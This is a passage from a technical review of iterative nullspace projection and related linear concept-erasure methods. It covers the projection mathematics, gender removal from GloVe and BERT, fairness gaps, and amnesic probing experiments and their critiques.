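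The loss on an example $x$ depends on the weights only through the score $w \cdot x + b$. By the chain rule, its gradient with respect to $w$ is some number $\alpha$ times $x$:

$$\nabla_w L = \alpha\, x$$

Each step therefore adds a multiple of a training vector to the weights. Because the weights start at zero, they are always a linear combination of training vectors. The training vectors all lie in the nullspace of $w_1$, and so does any linear combination of them, including $w_2$. Therefore $w_1 \cdot w_2 = 0$. The same argument applies in every later round, with all the earlier weight vectors in place of $w_1$.

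The argument about combinations holds for any loss that depends on $w$ through the score, whether or not the loss is convex. Convexity ensures that gradient descent can reach the best possible weights instead of getting stuck at a local optimum.

The starting point of training matters. In the example with $w_1 = (3, 4)$, all the projected points lie on the line $3x_1 + 4x_2 = 0$. If training starts at $(1, 0)$, the initial weights have a component $(0.36, 0.48)$ along $w_1$. Every update is parallel to the line and therefore orthogonal to $w_1$, so training never changes this component, and the final weights are not orthogonal to $w_1$.

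A penalty on the length of the weights removes this dependence. The weights' component along $w_1$ does not affect the score of any projected vector, but it makes the weights longer. The weights that minimize the penalized loss therefore have no component along $w_1$, wherever training starts. The classifiers in the word-vector experiment used such a penalty.

### From many projections to one

Multiplying projections does not generally give another projection. In the earlier example with rows $(1, 0, 0)$ and $(1, 1, 0)$, removing the component along each row in turn took $(2, 1, 5)$ to $(-0.5, 0.5, 5)$. Repeating both removals gives $(-0.25, 0.25, 5)$, whereas a projection would have left the vector unchanged the second time.

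Orthogonal weights prevent this problem. Scale $w_1$ and $w_2$ to length one and write $R_i = w_iw_i^\top$ for the projection onto the row space of classifier $i$, so that $P_i = I - R_i$. The product $R_2R_1$ contains the factor $w_2 \cdot w_1$, which is zero, and therefore

$$P_2P_1 = (I - R_2)(I - R_1) = I - R_1 - R_2$$

The right-hand side is the same in either order, so $P_1P_2 = P_2P_1$. Therefore $(P_2P_1)^2 = P_2^2P_1^2 = P_2P_1$, so the product is a projection. It sends every vector into both nullspaces and leaves unchanged any vector that lies in both. After $n$ rounds, $P$ is the orthogonal projection onto the intersection of all $n$ nullspaces, and every classifier trained in those rounds gives a constant output on the projected vectors.

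The results for a single projection then carry over. $Px$ is the nearest point to $x$ in the intersection, and the loss in squared distance between two vectors is the sum of the losses from each round:

$$\lVert Px - Px' \rVert^2 = \lVert x - x' \rVert^2 - \sum_{i=1}^{n} (w_i \cdot x - w_i \cdot x')^2$$

Each round may remove only a small part of the distance between two words, but 35 or 300 rounds can remove a large part.

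In *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023) write INLP as the identity minus the sum of the row-space projections. In exact arithmetic, and with orthogonal weights, this matrix equals the product of the nullspace projections.

In practice, training stops slightly short of the optimum and computers round every number, so the weights are only approximately orthogonal. Errors also build up when a program multiplies hundreds of matrices. The code by Ravfogel and colleagues therefore keeps the row-space projection $R_i$ from every round and uses an identity from Ben-Israel (2015):

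$$N(W_1) \cap \dots \cap N(W_n) = N(R_1 + \dots + R_n)$$

Here $N$ stands for the nullspace. To see why the identity holds, call the sum $Q$ and suppose that $Qx = 0$. Then

$$0 = x \cdot Qx = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert R_ix \rVert^2$$

A sum of squares is zero only if every term is zero, so $x$ has no component in any of the row spaces. Conversely, a vector with no component in any row space satisfies $Qx = 0$.

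In each round, the code adds the new $R_i$ to the sum $Q$, computes the orthogonal projection onto the nullspace of $Q$, and applies it to the original vectors rather than the already projected copy. This gives a valid projection even if the weights are not orthogonal. In the two-row example, the nullspace of $Q$ is the third axis, so $(2, 1, 5)$ moves to $(0, 0, 5)$, where both classifiers' scores are zero before the constant is added. Multiplying the vector by $I - Q$ would instead give $(-1.5, -0.5, 5)$, which is wrong because the rows are not orthogonal.

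Recent work still uses the same procedure. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which examines training checkpoints of the language model OLMo-3, defines $P$ as the product of single-round projections and stops at the majority baseline. In *Extracting Persona Subspaces Through Iterative Nullspace Projection For Modulation*, Malik and ElSherief (2026) apply the product to two chat models, Llama3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. They compare the models' internal vectors with and without an instruction to adopt a persona, such as one that answers only in Chinese. They then split each vector into $Px$ and $x - Px$, and scale the second part up or down to strengthen or weaken the persona. The two parts are at right angles only if $P$ is an orthogonal projection, so their method depends on the weights being orthogonal.

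### Gender in GloVe vectors

Ravfogel and colleagues first tested INLP on the problem that hand-picked directions had failed to solve. They took GloVe vectors for the 150,000 most common words and ranked the words along the direction from "he" to "she". The 7,500 words furthest towards each end formed the male and female classes, and 7,500 words with almost no component in this direction formed the neutral class. They set aside 30% of the 22,500 words for testing.

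The classifier was a linear support vector machine, which finds the boundary with the widest margin between classes. Before INLP, it distinguished male from female test words with 100% accuracy. After 35 rounds, its accuracy was 49.3%, about the same as guessing. A nonlinear network with one hidden layer still recovered gender with 85.0% accuracy.

These labels are based on where a word falls along the he-she direction in the original vectors, not on what people think of the word. That direction alone separates the classes by construction, so the initial 100% accuracy is unsurprising. The informative result is how many other directions predicted the same labels after that one was removed.

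To test whether INLP did better merely because it removed more directions, Ravfogel and colleagues compared ten learned directions with ten word-pair differences (54.4% against 80.7%). They counted each round as one direction, but a three-class classifier like the one in the main experiment has three rows, so ten rounds could remove up to 30 directions. The rerun by Haghighatkhah and colleagues makes it unlikely that these extra directions explain the whole difference. With two classes, which need only one row, 14 rounds were enough to reach chance.

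INLP also passed the clustering test that earlier methods had failed. Ravfogel and colleagues sorted the 2,000 most male-leaning and 2,000 most female-leaning words into two clusters and used the V-measure to score how well the clusters matched gender, from 0% for unrelated groupings to 100% for identical ones. The score fell from 100% to 0.31% after INLP. Male and female names also no longer differed significantly in the three word-association tests (p-values of 0.855, 0.302 and 0.761), though such tests are unreliable for the reasons Ethayarajh and colleagues gave.

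INLP only slightly improved the results of the neighbour test. When Ravfogel and colleagues repeated the test for professions, with 100 neighbours each, the correlation fell from 0.852 to 0.734. Gonen and Goldberg had found a slightly larger drop in the corresponding figure, from 0.747 to 0.606, after deleting a single direction from word2vec vectors. The two studies used different vectors, so this does not show that either method is better, but INLP has no clear advantage on this measure.

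Part of the remaining correlation may be harmless. "Chemist" is close in meaning to other scientific words, many of which had a male bias in the original vectors. The test still counts those words as male after the projection, even if the vectors no longer encode gender linearly. A method could bring the correlation to zero only by moving words with related meanings apart. The test therefore does not separate how much of the 0.734 correlation reflects gender from how much reflects subject matter.

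Ravfogel and colleagues also looked at the three nearest neighbours of 40 random words and concluded that INLP had not significantly damaged the meaning of the vectors. The neighbours of "couch" changed from "sofa", "sitting" and "bed" to "sofa", "couches" and "loveseat", which is arguably an improvement. Scores on word-similarity benchmarks rose. Later experiments traced this rise mainly to the loss of dimensions, not to the removal of gender.

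The neighbours of first names changed much more. The nearest neighbour of "Robert" went from "Richard" to "Pattinson", as in the actor Robert Pattinson, and that of "Sophia" went from "Anna" to "Hagia", as in the Hagia Sophia in Istanbul. Haghighatkhah and colleagues counted 43 changes among the 120 neighbours of the random words and 56 among those of the names. The loss of other names as neighbours is partly to be expected when gender is removed, but a program that has to recognize "Robert" as a first name would perform worse.

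### Placing the projection inside a network

Word vectors are only an input to other programs. To influence decisions, Ravfogel and colleagues applied INLP inside a classifier that predicts a task label $Y$, such as a person's profession. In such a network, a last linear layer turns the encoder's representation into scores. They proceed in four steps:

1. Train the whole network to predict $Y$ as well as possible.
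2. Run the training inputs through the encoder and collect their representations.
3. Use INLP to compute a projection $P$ that removes the attribute $Z$ from these representations.
4. Insert $P$ between the encoder and the last layer, keep the encoder fixed, and retrain only the last layer.

The last layer must be retrained because the old one may have relied on directions that $P$ removes. With new weights $W'$, the network's scores are $W'P\,\mathrm{enc}(x) + b$, where $\mathrm{enc}(x)$ is the encoder's output. Multiplying $W'$ and $P$ in advance gives a single matrix, so the finished network needs no extra layer and runs as fast as before.

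Unlike adversarial training, this procedure does not change the encoder. But the guarantee applies only at the point where one inserts $P$. A later nonlinear layer might recover the attribute, so the projection goes directly before the last linear layer.

An attribute can also be linearly guarded across the whole dataset but still predictable within one group, for example among nurses. In both experiments with task labels, Ravfogel and colleagues therefore trained each round's classifier only on examples from one randomly chosen task class, such as a single profession.

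### The TPR gap

A network may treat two groups differently even if its overall accuracy is high. To measure this, Ravfogel and colleagues used the true positive rate (TPR), the share of people who truly belong to class $y$ and whom the network assigns to that class. For a group $z$, this is

$$\mathrm{TPR}_{z,y} = P(\hat{Y} = y \mid Z = z,\ Y = y)$$

where $\hat{Y}$ is the network's prediction. The TPR gap is the difference between the two groups, $z$ and $z'$:

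$$\mathrm{Gap}_{z,y} = \mathrm{TPR}_{z,y} - \mathrm{TPR}_{z',y}$$

If a network correctly classifies 80% of male surgeons but only 60% of female surgeons, the gap for surgeons is 0.20. A gap of zero for every class means the network correctly classifies members of each class equally often in both groups. This condition is closely related to a fairness criterion called equal opportunity.

To get one number for many professions, Ravfogel and colleagues took the root mean square over the set $C$ of all classes:

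$$\mathrm{Gap}^{\mathrm{RMS}}_{z} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{y \in C} (\mathrm{Gap}_{z,y})^2}$$

Squaring prevents a gap in favour of men in one profession from cancelling a gap in favour of women in another, and it gives large gaps more weight.

Linear guarding does not guarantee a small gap. Ravfogel and colleagues state that their notion of fairness, in which the last layer has no linear access to the attribute, differs from criteria such as equal opportunity. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether removal reduces the gap.

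### Tweets with a controlled race imbalance

The first such experiment used the tweets from the adversarial study by Elazar and Goldberg, again with dialect as a stand-in for race. The data contained 50,000 tweets for each sentiment and the same number for each dialect group. The experiment varied how much sentiment and dialect overlapped. In the 0.8 condition, 80% of the happy tweets and 20% of the sad ones were in African American English. In the 0.5 condition, half of the tweets for each sentiment were.

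The encoder consisted of DeepMoji, a 2017 network trained to predict the emojis in millions of tweets, and one hidden layer after it. Ravfogel and colleagues trained the classifier to predict sentiment, applied INLP to the hidden layer's output, and retrained the final layer.

| Share of African American English in happy tweets | TPR gap: before, after INLP | Sentiment accuracy: before, after INLP |
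|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.19, 0.16 | 0.76, 0.75 |
| 0.6 | 0.29, 0.22 | 0.78, 0.74 |
| 0.7 | 0.38, 0.24 | 0.81, 0.66 |
| 0.8 | 0.45, 0.15 | 0.84, 0.67 |

Before INLP, both the accuracy and the gap grew with the imbalance, which suggests that the network used dialect as a shortcut for predicting sentiment. In the 0.8 condition, a rule based only on dialect would be right 80% of the time, so the network's accuracy of 0.84 is only a small improvement. INLP reduced the gap in this condition from 0.45 to 0.15.

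Some loss of accuracy is intended, since the network can no longer use the shortcut. But the network reached 0.76 in the balanced condition, where dialect does not predict sentiment. If INLP had removed only the shortcut in the 0.8 condition, accuracy should have stayed near 0.76. It fell to 0.67, so the projection probably also removed information about sentiment itself.

The balanced condition shows a different shortcoming, a remaining gap of 0.16. One can guess a tweet's dialect group from whether the retrained sentiment classifier predicts its sentiment correctly, choosing one group if it does and the other if it does not. Among tweets with the same true sentiment, split equally between the groups, this guess is right with probability $0.5 + \mathrm{Gap}/2$. That is 58% for a gap of 0.16, compared with 50% for a constant guess. The last layer is a linear classifier, so dialect was not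 linearly guarded within at least one sentiment class on the test data.

The results also depend on the number of rounds, which Ravfogel and colleagues describe as a somewhat arbitrary choice. In the 0.8 condition, the gap shrank considerably over the first 180 rounds with little loss of accuracy. After that, both the gap and accuracy fell more steeply. The figures in the table therefore reflect one trade-off between accuracy and a smaller gap, and users can choose a different one by changing the number of rounds.

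### Professions in online biographies

For a more realistic test, Ravfogel and colleagues predicted people's professions from short biographies that De-Arteaga and colleagues (2019) had collected from the web. Each biography was labeled with a gender and one of 28 professions. The training set had about 256,000 of the 393,423 biographies still available, and the test set had about 98,000.

The experiment used three representations of each biography. The first, a bag of words, counts how often each vocabulary word occurs. The second adds up the word vectors from FastText, a word-vector program similar to word2vec. The third is the vector that BERT's last layer produces for a special marker at the start of the text. A logistic classifier then predicted the profession from each representation, without retraining of FastText or BERT.

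| Representation | INLP rounds | Accuracy: before, after | RMS TPR gap: before, after | Correlation of gap with share of women: before, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bag of words | 100 | 78.2%, 80.1% | 0.203, 0.124 | 0.894, 0.670 |
| FastText | 150 | 78.1%, 73.0% | 0.184, 0.089 | 0.896, 0.425 |
| BERT | 300 | 80.9%, 75.2% | 0.184, 0.095 | 0.883, 0.470 |

For BERT, the gap fell by almost half, and accuracy fell by 5.7 percentage points. The last column measures whether the network's errors follow existing stereotypes. Before INLP, the more women a profession had, the more the network favoured women when recognizing its members. INLP weakened this relationship but did not eliminate it.

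De-Arteaga and colleagues had instead tried deleting names and pronouns from the biographies, but with word vectors the correlation was still 0.71. INLP reduced it to 0.425 while leaving every "she" and "Mr." in the text, so it must have removed subtler signs of gender as well.

The accuracy figures are harder to interpret. With one dimension removed per round, 300 rounds delete 39% of BERT's 768 dimensions, whereas 100 rounds delete only a tiny part of a bag of words, which has one dimension per vocabulary word. The bag of words lost the smallest share of its dimensions and was the only representation whose accuracy rose. Ravfogel and colleagues did not report accuracy after removing the same number of random directions, so their results do not separate the effect of removing gender from the effect of removing dimensions.

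The rerun by Haghighatkhah and colleagues adds to this uncertainty. For BERT, they report that the gap fell from 0.153 to 0.065, while accuracy was 74.7% both before and after INLP. For the bag of words, accuracy fell from 77.6% to 77.1% instead of rising. The gap shrinks in both sets of results, but the effect on accuracy remains unsettled.

The bag of words also shows which words lost influence. The weights of the gendered words "ms.", "mr.", "his" and "her" changed most, but those of "specializes", "english" and "practices" also changed a lot. Similarly, the first FastText direction separates "his" and "he" from "herself" and "she", but a later one has "preschool" and "caregivers" at its female end, and another has years such as 1935 and 1955 at its male end. Ravfogel and colleagues could not tell whether such directions reflect real differences in how people write about men and women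 or accidents of the data. If they are accidents, the later rounds remove information unrelated to gender.

The 2020 experiments showed that a projection learned from labels could bring a linear gender classifier down to chance, where ten hand-picked directions could not, and substantially reduce the TPR gap without retraining the encoder. The models tested date from 2014 (GloVe) to 2018 (BERT) and are far smaller than current language models. Ravfogel and colleagues released their code, the projected GloVe vectors and the BERT projection. They urged users not to treat the vectors as gender-neutral, because they had used one simple definition of gender association and tested it on only a few benchmarks. They computed the BERT projection only for the biographies, and it applies only to the marker's vector in layer 12. Anyone who uses it must retrain the linear layer that follows.

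## Removal as a test of what a model uses (from 2020)

A probe can show that a network's vectors contain an attribute, but not that the network uses it. Elazar and colleagues cite experiments in which probes beat chance even on meaningless labels, and others in which networks encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require. Soon after INLP appeared, they used it to build a more direct test of use, called amnesic probing. If a network relies on parts of speech to predict words, removing that information from its vectors should make its predictions worse. If the predictions barely change, parts of speech probably contribute little.

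Amnesic probing requires a more selective projection than fairness does. Losing some unrelated information is tolerable when the goal is to hide gender from a classifier, but in amnesic probing that loss can lower accuracy for reasons that have nothing to do with the attribute.

### Removing grammar from BERT's last layer

BERT learns to predict hidden words from their context. Its last layer produces a vector for each position, and an output layer turns that vector into a score for every word in the vocabulary. Elazar and colleagues used 100,000 labelled words to learn an INLP projection for one linguistic property at a time. They applied it to the last layer's vectors and passed the results to the output layer without retraining anything, so any change in the predictions comes from the projection.

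The experiments covered six properties. Two were part-of-speech tags, one from a coarse set of 12 and one from a fine set of 45. The other four were dependency labels (a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object), named-entity labels (for names of things such as people and places), whether a word starts a phrase, and whether it ends one.

Deleting dimensions can hurt a network whatever they contain, so one control removes as many random directions as INLP did. A drop in accuracy counts as evidence only if it is larger than the drop from this control. A second control restores the removed labels by giving each projected vector 32 extra numbers that encode the word's true label, then retrains the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the missing label is enough to explain the damage. If not, INLP must have removed something else too.

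In the main experiment, BERT could see the word it had to predict, so its accuracy before removal was about 94%.

| Removed property | Directions | Probe accuracy before removal | Word accuracy after removal | After random removal | With labels given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 738 | 76.00% | 7.05% | 12.31% | 73.78% |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.50% | 12.31% | 56.47% | 92.68% |
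| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.34% | 61.92% | 89.65% | 97.26% |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.53% | 83.14% | 92.56% | 96.06% |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.12% | 94.21% | 93.75% | 96.96% |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.09% | 94.32% | 93.86% | 96.93% |

Removing coarse part of speech gave the clearest positive result, cutting accuracy from 94.12% to 61.92%. Accuracy fell by less than five points when the same number of random directions was removed. Removing phrase boundaries changed almost nothing, although a probe could find them with about 84% accuracy. The comparison is not very informative for dependency labels, because the random control reduced accuracy to 12.31%.

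Across the six properties, probe accuracy did not correlate with importance (rank correlation 0.085, p = 0.871). Six data points are enough to detect only a very strong correlation, so this is weak evidence that none exists. The phrase boundaries are better evidence that high probe accuracy does not imply importance, since they were easy to read from a layer whose output did not depend on them.

When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, the pattern was similar. Removing coarse part of speech lowered accuracy from 56.98% to 33.28%, while removing random directions lowered it only to 54.55%. The loss varied widely by part of speech, with accuracy falling from 78.01% to 4.28% on conjunctions and from 82.29% to 16.64% on determiners (words such as "the" and "a"), but only from 42.91% to 34.26% on nouns. After the removal, BERT often replaced function words with content words,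 for example "and" with "rotate". At 12,700 positions that called for a determiner, a conjunction or punctuation, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after.

### What a drop in accuracy can show

A drop larger than the random control's shows that the output layer depends on the removed directions, but not necessarily on the attribute, because a classifier can use any feature that correlates with the labels. Kumar and colleagues later proved that probes do pick up such features. For example, among function words, only a few are determiners, so the directions that separate determiners from other words may also carry much of what identifies the word "the". If so, removing them would make BERT lose the word itself along with its grammatical category. The switch to nouns and verbs shows that the category was lost, but it doesn't rule out the loss of other information.

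The label control addresses this problem, but its results must be compared with the right baseline. When Elazar and colleagues added labels to the original vectors and retrained, accuracy rose three to four points above the usual 94%, so full recovery means about 97% or 98%. Accuracy reaches that level with coarse part of speech and falls about five points short with fine part of speech. With dependency labels it falls more than 20 points short, so INLP must have removed a good deal besides the dependency labels.

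Even full recovery does not prove that INLP removed only the target property. As Elazar and colleagues acknowledge, INLP may also have removed unrelated properties whose loss the network can make up for once it has the labels. Retraining may also account for part of the recovery, because a new output layer can learn to use whatever information remains. A run with retraining but no labels would separate the effect of retraining from that of the labels.

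A result of no change is limited in a different way, because it applies only to the layer where the property was removed. Elazar and colleagues suggested that BERT uses phrase boundaries in earlier layers, and tested this by removing each property from one layer at a time and running the rest of the network. With the word hidden, removing phrase starts did the most damage at layers 5 and 7, and removing phrase ends did the most at layer 6. The null result at the last layer therefore does not mean that BERT ignores phrase boundaries.

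Later layers can also rebuild a removed property. Elazar and colleagues removed coarse part of speech from one of the first seven layers while the word was visible, and new probes on later layers came within about 6 to 13 points of their usual accuracy. *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability* (2024) treats this as evidence that BERT does not encode the property only linearly. Part of speech largely follows from the word itself, so a layer that still receives the word's identity can recompute it. Elazar and colleagues say that what they removed only approximates the abstract property, and they urge caution about causal interpretations.

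### Repeating the test with fewer directions

Many of these doubts come from the number of directions INLP deletes. In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) repeated the part-of-speech experiment with a method that removes only the directions along which the averages of the attribute groups differ. They used 18 tags, kept the words visible, and removed the tags from one layer of BERT at a time.

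Twenty rounds of INLP reduced the rank of the vectors (the number of dimensions they span) by 360, but a classifier could still predict the tags better than always guessing the most common tag. LEACE reduced the rank by 17. The layer that seemed to matter most also differed between the methods. INLP did the most damage at layer 6, whereas LEACE had only mild effects until layer 8 and its largest effect at layer 11.

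Belrose and colleagues conclude that the causal effect of part of speech is concentrated in layer 11. Elazar and colleagues had already found this with INLP in the original study. When the word was visible, removing coarse part of speech from layer 11 reduced performance by 40.99 points more than removing random directions did. The difference in results may come from the control as much as from the removal method. Elazar and colleagues subtracted the effect of removing an equal number of random directions at each layer. The LEACE study's random control removed 18 dimensions, which is a suitable comparison for LEACE but not for INLP, which deleted 360.

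Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) reran the experiment more fully in *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, repeating the test and both controls for three of the six properties. They used INLP, LEACE and mean projection. Mean projection takes the difference between each class's average vector and the average of all other vectors, and removes these directions in a single orthogonal projection. The accuracies below are for visible words, for which accuracy before removal was 94.12%.

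| Method | Dependency label: after removal, after random removal | Fine part of speech: same | Coarse part of speech: same |
|---|---|---|---|
| INLP (779, 765 and 240 directions) | 8.74%, 4.67% | 14.60%, 4.86% | 72.95%, 90.21% |
| Mean projection (41, 45 and 12) | 79.49%, 93.98% | 65.39%, 93.85% | 86.87%, 94.05% |
| LEACE (41, 45 and 12) | 86.82%, 93.71% | 70.96%, 94.01% | 90.18%, 93.95% |

With mean projection and LEACE, removing the property always lowers accuracy more than removing random directions, which has almost no effect. Restoring the labels brings accuracy back to between 96.5% and 97%, compared with 87.06% for dependency labels after INLP. These results support the claim that BERT's output layer uses all three properties.

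The size of an effect also depends strongly on the removal method. The loss from removing dependency labels shrinks from 85 points with INLP to 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. With INLP, dependency labels seem slightly more important than fine part of speech, but with either of the other methods, removing them does much less damage than removing fine part of speech. Most of the original 87-point drop for dependency labels therefore probably occurred because INLP removed other information too. The pattern across word classes is more stable, since all three methods hurt determiners, conjunctions and pronouns most.

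In two of the three INLP cases, removing random directions did more damage than removing the learned ones. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues conclude that INLP cannot establish a causal link in those cases. This is correct, but partly because the control is flawed. INLP's directions overlap, so removing 779 of them reduced the rank of the test vectors by only 629. Random directions are almost always independent, so in BERT's 768 dimensions, removing 779 of them deletes everything except rounding error, and removing 765 leaves only three dimensions.

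The reported similarities between the vectors before and after removal support this explanation. If a projection removes $n$ independent random directions from vectors with $d$ entries, the cosine between a vector and its projection is about

$$\sqrt{1 - n/d}$$

For $n = 240$ and $d = 768$, this gives 0.83, the value that Dobrzeniecka and colleagues measured. For 765 directions it gives 0.06, and they measured 0.05. The accuracy of 4.67% also appears in the original study, after removing 820 random directions. It is presumably what BERT scores when it predicts the same word everywhere.

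The control thus removes at least as many dimensions as INLP and often more. This strengthens the original result for coarse part of speech, since INLP did more harm without removing more dimensions. But for dependency labels, the control left almost nothing to compare with. A fair control should match the reduction in rank rather than the number of directions.

Matching the rank may still not be enough, because a learned direction can carry much more of the variation in the vectors than a random one. *Decomposing the Depth Profile of Fine-Tuning* (2026) therefore uses LEACE to remove negation, sentiment and entailment from BERT and compares the effect with random removals of matching energy. It also checks whether each removal affects the intended task more than other tasks, and 8 of 11 checks succeeded. In one of the other three, accuracy before removal was 96.3%, which left no room to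 detect a drop.

### Removing a property from every layer

Because later layers can rebuild a property, Belrose and colleagues also removed part of speech from every layer in turn. They fitted LEACE to the first layer's vectors, passed the altered vectors on, fitted it again to the next layer's vectors, and continued through the last layer. They call this procedure "concept scrubbing". They say INLP cannot be used this way because its collateral damage would turn the output into gibberish.

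They tested seven models from the LLaMA and Pythia families. They measured the average number of bits needed to encode each byte of text using the model's predictions, so lower is better. They also ran SAL, an earlier method that does not adjust for correlations between features.

| Model | Unchanged | Random removal | LEACE | SAL | Word frequencies alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 0.69 | 0.69 | 1.73 | 3.24 | 2.90 |
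| LLaMA 30B | 0.62 | 0.62 | 1.96 | 3.16 | 2.90 |
| Pythia 160M | 0.90 | 0.99 | 2.79 | 3.53 | 2.66 |
| Pythia 12B | 0.62 | 0.63 | 3.20 | 4.69 | 2.66 |

Belrose and colleagues see strong evidence that language models rely heavily on linearly encoded part of speech. They add that an experiment with SAL alone would have overestimated the effect. The last column suggests that the LEACE figures may be overestimates too. After scrubbing, Pythia 12B predicts text worse than a rule that uses only how often each token occurs. A model that lacked only part-of-speech information should still do better than that. Part of the loss probably arises because each layer receives vectors unlike any it received in training.

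### Tests on newer networks

Many studies remove only the direction their probe found, then judge from the change in the network's accuracy whether it needs the attribute. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this can mislead in two ways. Suppose a network stores a yes-or-no value $y$ twice, as $(y, y)$, and the probe uses the first entry. Removing that entry leaves $(0, y)$, and a new probe can still read $y$ from the second. If later layers use the first entry, the network's accuracy collapses even though the information is still there. If they use the second, accuracy stays the same even though the network needs $y$.

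Jiang trained small networks on three formal tasks, such as tracking whether a string has contained an odd or even number of ones so far. After one direction was removed, a new probe came within 0.02 of the original accuracy in 58 of 60 runs. Jiang then ran INLP for up to 100 rounds and deleted the subspace it found inside the running network. On two of the tasks, deleting the single direction had reduced accuracy above chance by at most 4.9%. Deleting the INLP subspace reduced it by between 78% and 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and network type, while deleting random subspaces of equal size reduced it by at most 3.9%.

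In the third task, counting nested brackets, a large removal again spoiled the comparison. Deleting 100 random directions out of 128 reduced the networks' accuracy above chance by between 31% and 64%. Jiang therefore compared them at 32 directions, where deleting the probe's subspace lowered the transformer's accuracy above chance by 83% and deleting a random one lowered it by 4%. Energy did not explain such differences either, since deleting single random directions with about as much variance as the probe's direction lowered accuracy above chance by at most 0.4%.

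Jiang also fine-tuned two small pretrained language models on the odd-or-even task. Removing 256 directions eliminated 71% of Pythia-160M's accuracy above chance and 89% of Mamba-130M's, compared with 2.4% and 1.3% for random subspaces. But removing up to 256 directions made the value linearly unreadable in only 4 of 16 runs on pretrained models. Jiang regards the drops as a lower bound on the accuracy that would be lost with complete erasure. The drops may overstate how much the models rely on the value itself, because the removed directions can carry other information too.

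One run, on a small Mamba network, had the opposite outcome. INLP had to remove 23 directions to bring a new probe's accuracy down to 51.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing, and the network still solved the task perfectly well. It evidently did not need the value to be linearly readable at that layer. Jiang therefore claims only that removal can show that a network needs certain directions to solve a task, not that the computation takes place in them.

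*Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) also shows the risk of relying on a single direction, using a probe that recognizes memorized passages in Pythia-70M. Projecting out its direction at one depth reduced the probe's signal there from 0.643 to 0.161, yet the model kept reciting the passages. The average probability of each memorized token fell by at most about 11%. The paper concludes that the direction a probe uses and the structure that produces recall are separable. However, the signal partly recovered two layers later, so the experiment shows only that the model can recite without this direction at this depth, not that it can recite without the information.

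In larger chat models, the main difficulty is that removal can damage the model's ability to answer at all. Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, studied four models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. They added directions to the models' internal vectors to make the models describe themselves as more or less willing to take risks. When they removed 12 directions linked to superficial features, such as quantities and answer format, during the questionnaires, the effect of the added directions disappeared. Removing random subspaces of the same rank left 99% of the effect intact.

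Kocielnik and colleagues also checked the models without any added direction and found that the removal shifted their answers there too. The effect may therefore have disappeared because the models could no longer answer the questionnaire normally, not because it depended on the removed content. The result would still be a clear success by the standard of amnesic probing. A random control cannot detect this problem, since removing random directions rarely disrupts the answer format.

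### Removing a value or replacing it

Some critics doubt that removal is the right intervention. *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?* (Canby, Davies and colleagues, 2024) tested BERT on sentences such as "the boy with the keys" followed by a hidden verb, where the model must choose "locks" over "lock". The paper measured completeness, which is how fully an intervention changes the number (singular or plural) of the subject, and selectivity, which is how little it changes the number of the nearby noun. Both scores run from 0 to 1 and come from separate probes trained on unaltered vectors.

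| Method, last layer | Completeness | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|
| INLP | 0.33 | 0.78 |
| R-LACE | 0.30 | 0.78 |
| AlterRep | 1.00 | 0.72 |

R-LACE, a 2022 method, searches for the small subspace whose removal most reduces the performance of the best linear classifier. AlterRep uses the same classifiers as INLP, but it moves the vector to the other side of their boundaries instead of deleting its component along their directions. For example, AlterRep changes the number encoded in the vector from singular to plural, while INLP tries to erase the distinction.

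INLP's low completeness does not necessarily mean that a lot of information about number remained. Canby and colleagues point out that every English noun has a number, so no sentence corresponds to the projected vector. Their probes had never been given such vectors, which alone may explain any confident answers. BERT's later layers had never been given them either, so a drop in accuracy after removal may partly measure how a network handles unfamiliar input. Replacement avoids some of this problem, because "boys" is a real alternative to "boy", but it tests how the output depends on the attribute's value rather than whether the network can work without the attribute.

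A removal test is also more convincing if it predicts a specific new behaviour, not just a loss of accuracy. *Do Language Models Track Entities Across State Changes?* (2026) applies this idea to stories in which objects are put into and taken out of boxes. Probes suggested that language models attach a "removed" tag to an object. If the models use the tag, erasing it with INLP should make them list the object again and leave the other objects unchanged. The study concludes that the models do use such a tag, and that it applies to the object as a whole rather than to its place in a particular box. The corresponding test for putting an object into a box worked only in a few early layers.

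None of these checks compares an estimated effect with a known one. Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026) made this comparison possible in *LIBERTy* by generating texts, including CVs, from an explicit causal model. They can change one attribute, such as a candidate's race, update whatever depends on it, and generate the matching text. The difference between a classifier's outputs on the two texts gives a reference value for the attribute's effect. Across five models, methods that compare each text with similar texts performed best overall, ahead of linear erasure, though Toker and colleagues still found substantial room for improvement.

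## Why the classifier's own direction is a poor one to remove (2022)

INLP took 12 to 14 rounds to hide gender in GloVe vectors, and the BERT experiment on biographies used 300. In 2020, its developers took this as a sign that gender occupies many directions. Two papers from 2022 instead support the view that removing one well-chosen direction is enough, but that INLP usually removes a different one. The direction that best predicts an attribute is generally not the one whose removal makes the attribute unpredictable.

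### How a good classifier uses noise

Suppose the representations have two entries and the data contain equally many female and male words. The difference between the two group averages is $\Delta = (1, 0)$, so the groups differ in the first entry and have the same average in the second. Within each group, both entries have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.8, which gives the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.8 \\ 0.8 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

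The second entry contains no information about gender on its own, but it helps a classifier. When a word's first entry is high by chance, its second entry is usually high too. Subtracting 0.8 times the second entry from the first cancels much of this chance variation. The variance within each group falls from 1 to 0.36, while the groups' averages stay one unit apart. If both groups follow normal distributions, a classifier that uses only the first entry is right 69% of the time, and one with the weights $(1, -0.8)$ is right 80% of the time.

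No other weights do better. A linear classifier separates two groups well if their average scores are far apart compared with the spread of scores within each group, so the quantity to maximize is

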